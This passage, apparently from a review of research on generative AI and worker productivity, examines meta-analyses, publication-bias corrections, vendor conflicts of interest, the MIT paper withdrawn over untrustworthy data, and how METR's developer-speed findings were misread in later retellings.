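The 1.5% figure rests on the assumption that the true effect is the same everywhere, which hardly anyone would defend. Under that assumption, estimates are weighted only by their precision, so one with a standard error of 0.1 points counts as much as 10,000 with a standard error of 10 points, even if the precise estimate came from an unusual task.

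The first correction fits a straight line to the estimates and their standard errors, then takes the line's value at a standard error of zero, which represents a perfectly precise study. The line rises by about 1.5 points for each extra point of standard error, so it predicts a gain of 22.5% at a standard error of 10 points and 7.4% at zero.

A straight line can correct too much, because publication bias barely affects precise studies. In the example with a true gain of 10%, a line through the rows for 5 and 20 points gives only 2% for a perfectly precise study. A curve based on the square of the standard error gives 12%, which is closer. Researchers therefore usually switch to the curve once the first correction suggests a real effect. Coupé and Wu did so, which brought their estimate back to 16.7%.

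They conclude that publication bias isn't a major factor, but their tables support a less confident reading. The link between estimates and standard errors was strong in the first correction and insignificant in the second. They chose between weighting methods using AIC, a measure of fit where lower is better. The version that gives 7.4% has an AIC of −71, compared with 10 for the version that gives 16.7%, but AIC values aren't always comparable between models with different corrections. The evidence is consistent with an average anywhere from about 7% to 17%.

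The difference affects forecasts. According to Coupé and Wu, the economist Daron Acemoglu averaged just two studies, by Noy and Zhang and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, to estimate a 27% saving on the tasks that AI affects. He multiplied this by an exposed share of 57% to get an overall saving of about 15%. Replacing 27% with 16.7% would lower the overall saving to 9.5%, and replacing it with 7.4% would lower it to 4.2%.

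Coupé and Wu also compared experiments with studies of events such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The percentage gains were almost the same, about 1 point lower in experiments with a standard error of 7 points. But when they measured each result as a correlation between AI use and output, experiments showed a significantly stronger link. This may be because a correlation also depends on how much output varies for other reasons. Experiments that give everyone the same task remove much of that variation, so the same percentage gain produces a higher correlation.

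The 17% estimate also combines measures of quantity, such as time or items produced, with measures of quality, such as a grade for creativity. The estimated gain was 22.5% for quantity and 8% for quality, and the gain in quality was not statistically significant. The difference between the two could be due to chance, but their average would be of little use to a manager planning staff numbers.

### Programming studies in and outside the laboratory

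A narrower set of studies might be easier to average. For *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) screened more than 8,000 records and kept 23 studies. Fourteen of them measured productivity and supplied 16 effects, while the rest measured only how well students learned.

Maier and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation and adjusted slightly for small samples. The pooled effect was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58), which doesn't mean a 33% gain. For a task that takes 100 minutes on average, an effect of 0.33 is a saving of about 17 minutes if the standard deviation is 50 minutes, and about 7 minutes if it is 20.

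| Group | Number of effects | Average g | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Companies | 4 | 0.19 | No |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 | No |
| Higher risk of bias | 10 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Lower risk of bias | 6 | 0.08 | No |

The differences between settings were statistically significant (p = 0.005). Maier and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments may overestimate what companies can expect from coding assistants. That is plausible, but g exaggerates the contrast because it divides each effect by the standard deviation. Before the Copilot trial at Microsoft, developers in the control group averaged 9.4 commits a week, with a standard deviation of 14.9. A 14% gain would be about 1.3 commits, or a g of 0.09. On a set task that takes 100 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 28, a 14% saving gives a g of 0.5.

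The comparison by risk of bias is hard to separate from the comparison by setting, because all seven laboratory effects were rated high-risk. Common problems were a lack of preregistration and, in experiments where people worked both with and without AI, analyses that ignored what they learned along the way. The gap between higher-risk and lower-risk studies wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.089), and differences in the kind of task could explain it as easily as the flaws.

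The same overlap complicates the search for publication bias. Egger's test, which checks whether imprecise studies report larger effects, was strongly positive (p < 0.001). Trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the distribution, found none. Maier and colleagues suggest that real differences between studies caused the pattern. Small laboratory experiments on easy tasks and large field studies of ordinary work would produce it even if researchers had published everything.

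They also added the studies one at a time in order of publication, and the average settled at 0.33 and didn't rise as models improved. They infer from this that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. A running average is poor evidence for that, because it always includes the old studies, and most of the early ones were laboratory experiments. If newer tools helped more but researchers had moved to harder settings, the average could stay level. The search also ended in December 2025, and six of the 14 studies tested GitHub Copilot.

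### When one average means little

Both meta-analyses report I², the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. I² was 99% for the programming studies and 99.9% for Coupé and Wu's collection. A high I² can partly reflect very precise studies, so the spread of effects is more informative. For the programming studies, the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.47 around the average of 0.33. If they follow a bell curve, about a quarter are below zero, and the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3. The interval from 0.09 to 0.58 describes only the uncertainty about the average.

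The pooled average also depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. If nine teams test AI on a toy web server and one tests it on a large, old project, the average mostly reflects the effect on toy web servers, regardless of how programmers usually spend their time. More studies of the same kind would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't represent programmers' usual work any better.

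Pooling makes more sense when studies tested similar tools, counted the same outcome and were each too small to give a precise estimate, as with the three company trials of Copilot. Those trials took place in different kinds of business, but their combined figure can still be read clearly as the percentage change in completed pull requests among users of one autocomplete tool.

Because the 45 papers they reviewed used 187 different measures, Wittig and colleagues counted how often results were positive instead of calculating an average. Among 167 results, 71% of those based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Results were positive 81% of the time when a paper gave only a general tendency, and 54% of the time when it reported a statistical test.

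Some survey questions made it almost impossible to report that AI had reduced productivity. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved" may mean that AI made no difference or that it slowed them down. Wittig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because they treated several results from the same paper as independent.

### Who employs the researchers and holds the data

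*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI in software development, lists several companies with a commercial interest in the research they fund or publish. GitHub funded controlled studies of its own product, Copilot. The consulting firm McKinsey published estimates of productivity gains and also sells help with adopting AI. Stack Overflow, whose business depends on how programmers look for answers, surveys them about AI. The review calls GitHub's studies methodologically rigorous but tells readers to take the funding into account.

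Some vendors can benefit commercially from bad news about AI. Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineering work, and CodeRabbit, which sells tools for reviewing code, can both gain when companies worry that AI-written code is piling up unreviewed.

A company can also influence a study by supplying the data. Microsoft, Accenture and the unnamed manufacturer ran the Copilot trials to decide whether or how widely to adopt the tool, then shared the results with Cui and colleagues. Accenture and the manufacturer were potential customers, so they had good reason to want an accurate answer, but Microsoft owned the product. According to the paper's opening note, two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft and two others received money from an MIT initiative on generative AI. The note doesn't cover whether the companies could review the paper before publication.

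Such a right would matter even if no company ever used it, because researchers might avoid results that could make them lose access to the next dataset. The redactions in METR's assessment of research at Anthropic show how much control a data owner can have.

Researchers who register their main outcome and method before seeing the data can't later pick whichever version looks best. If AI had no effect and a team tested three unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result would be 14% (1 − 0.95³). Cui and colleagues describe their study as "post-registered" because the registry entry came after the trials had ended, so it can't show which outcome or weighting they would have chosen in advance. But they reported results for pull requests, commits and builds, including the insignificant result for commits, so readers can see how the findings depend on the choice of outcome.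 They also reported the abandoned Accenture trial, in which the estimated effect was negative.

Independent researchers have incentives too, since a surprising result attracts attention. Birchtree's blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents* says METR's slowdown finding was "all over the place" in 2025, but the blogger came across the February 2026 update only some time after METR published it. This is one person's experience, but it fits a familiar pattern in which corrections reach fewer people than the original finding.

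Reports of large productivity gains spread more easily than a result of 8% with a wide margin of error. *Vibe Coding* found that the 55% figure from the toy web server experiment was the most repeated productivity number in its sources.

### Do vendors' studies find larger effects?

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a study more carefully. Showing that it distorted the results would require comparing vendors' studies with independent ones that used similar tasks, tools and outcomes. Neither meta-analysis reports such a comparison.

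Wittig and colleagues came closest to testing whether vendor funding affects results. They compared grey literature, which is published outside the usual academic channels, with the rest of the literature and found no significant difference in how often the results were positive. But grey literature is only a rough stand-in for vendor-funded research, because independent researchers also publish outside journals and vendors' employees also publish in them.

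*Vibe Coding* ranks productivity claims by the quality of their evidence and finds that the boldest claims have the weakest support. It mixes time savings, survey answers and the share of code that AI wrote, and it ranks some studies lower because a vendor ran them. The ranking gives good reason to distrust a chief executive's remark on an earnings call, but it doesn't show how much a vendor's involvement changes the result of a randomized trial.

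The experiments with set tasks allow a crude check for a vendor effect. Researchers at Microsoft and GitHub, Google, Figma and Anthropic took part in four of them, which found time savings of 56%, 21%, 20% and 8%. The two university-led experiments, on professional writing and on consultants' work on a shoe launch, found savings of 40% and 25%. The average saving was 26% in the experiments with company researchers and 33% in the other two. Six experiments on six different tasks can't rule out a vendor effect, but the results give no sign of a large one.

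Vendors could still influence the evidence without changing any result. They may choose tasks that suit their product, or publish only the trials that went well. An outsider can't tell from the published trials whether others were withheld.

### The materials-science paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, MIT PhD student Aidan Toner-Rodgers posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials to 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The best scientists supposedly gained the most.

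The paper had no obvious vendor behind it, and the leading MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had praised it. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, describes how it was discredited. In January 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts. He thought the technology seemed too advanced for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret.

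Later that month, Corning filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, which could have made emails look as if they came from the company. The World Intellectual Property Organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address, and it transferred the address to Corning. Corning and 3M both told the newspaper that they hadn't run the experiment or shared any data.

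Two earlier drafts also gave different figures. The April 2024 draft reported that the scientists worked in 421 teams and that AI produced more than three-quarters of the ideas. The September draft reported 221 teams and an AI share of 57%. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that the data-use agreement was fake, because the company had wanted to pull out.

In May 2025, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the site that hosted the paper to mark it as withdrawn. The university didn't publish the findings of its internal review, citing student privacy laws.

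Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank both cited Toner-Rodgers's paper. Those publications, dated 27 March and 1 April 2025, appeared after MIT began its confidential review in February and before it warned the public in May. Toner-Rodgers was still presenting the work in early March.

A physicist who works on computational materials science listed warning signs about the retracted paper in *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One was that the data looked suspiciously clean, with nearly every measure statistically significant. Real company trials are rarely so tidy. The Copilot trial at Microsoft, for example, had low uptake and ended early.

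Firms often insist on anonymity, and the customer support study and one of the Copilot trials used data from unnamed firms, so anonymity alone isn't a reason to doubt a study. The problem with the student's paper was that nobody else seems to have had contact with the company or checked the raw data. After the scandal, MIT's economists discussed examining graduate students' raw data. The paper isn't among the 45 studies in Coupé and Wu's meta-analysis, so their 17% estimate doesn't depend on it.

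### How METR's results changed in retelling

METR published the data from its trials, so outsiders can check the numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how to measure time saved by AI, reanalysed the first trial and found a slowdown of 18.8%, nearly the same as METR's 19%. But with a method designed for small samples, the interval ran from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, which just includes zero.

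The paper also shows that the same data can produce different headline figures. METR's 19% is the change in the typical time per task, calculated from logarithms. Total hours rose by about 24%, and the unadjusted gap was 34%. The first two figures differ because AI made the times more spread out. Suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI, and with AI one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours. On a logarithmic scale, halving and doubling cancel out, so the average doesn't change. But the total rises by 25%, from 2 hours to 2.5. An employer paying by the hour would care about the total.

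None of these figures shows how often AI helped, because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. By the paper's calculation, the data are compatible with AI having sped up anywhere from 2.6% to 82% of the tasks.

METR's second trial was easier to misread because METR reported "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers. The minus sign means less time, since the same paragraph gives the first trial's slowdown as a positive number, but a negative speedup is literally a slowdown.

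In METR's follow-up, the estimate for the original developers reversed, from 19% more time to 18% less. *Vibe Coding* misread METR's −18% as a slowdown. It wrote the first result as −19%, using a minus sign for lower productivity, put the −18% beside it, and concluded that the estimate was "essentially unchanged". The review did report METR's warnings about selection effects and very weak evidence.

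Other people made the opposite mistake. *METR's developer productivity research* corrects posts that called the −18% change in task time a productivity boost. The posts had the direction right but ignored the wide confidence interval and METR's own view that the data were unreliable. They also got the size wrong, because 18% less time means 22% more output per hour. But the correction exaggerates too, saying that developers won't work without AI, whereas METR says that selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

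*The Substrate Collapse* (2026), a paper about measuring who understands a piece of code, gives a much better account of METR's follow-up. It explains that the trial produced no reliable estimate, lists the refusals, the pay cut and the difficulty of timing people who run several agents, and reports that METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up. But it dates the tools to 2026, although the trial began in August 2025 and METR's results refer to late-2025 AI. It also attributes the original slowdown largely to reviewing and integrating AI's output, which the first trial couldn't establish.

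The choice of summary method also affects the estimate from the second trial. *Counting the Bandages* gets the same 18% time saving for the returning developers using logarithms, but 25% using a method that gives long tasks more weight. These savings correspond to 1.22 and 1.33 times the output per hour. The paper draws no further conclusion from so few developers.
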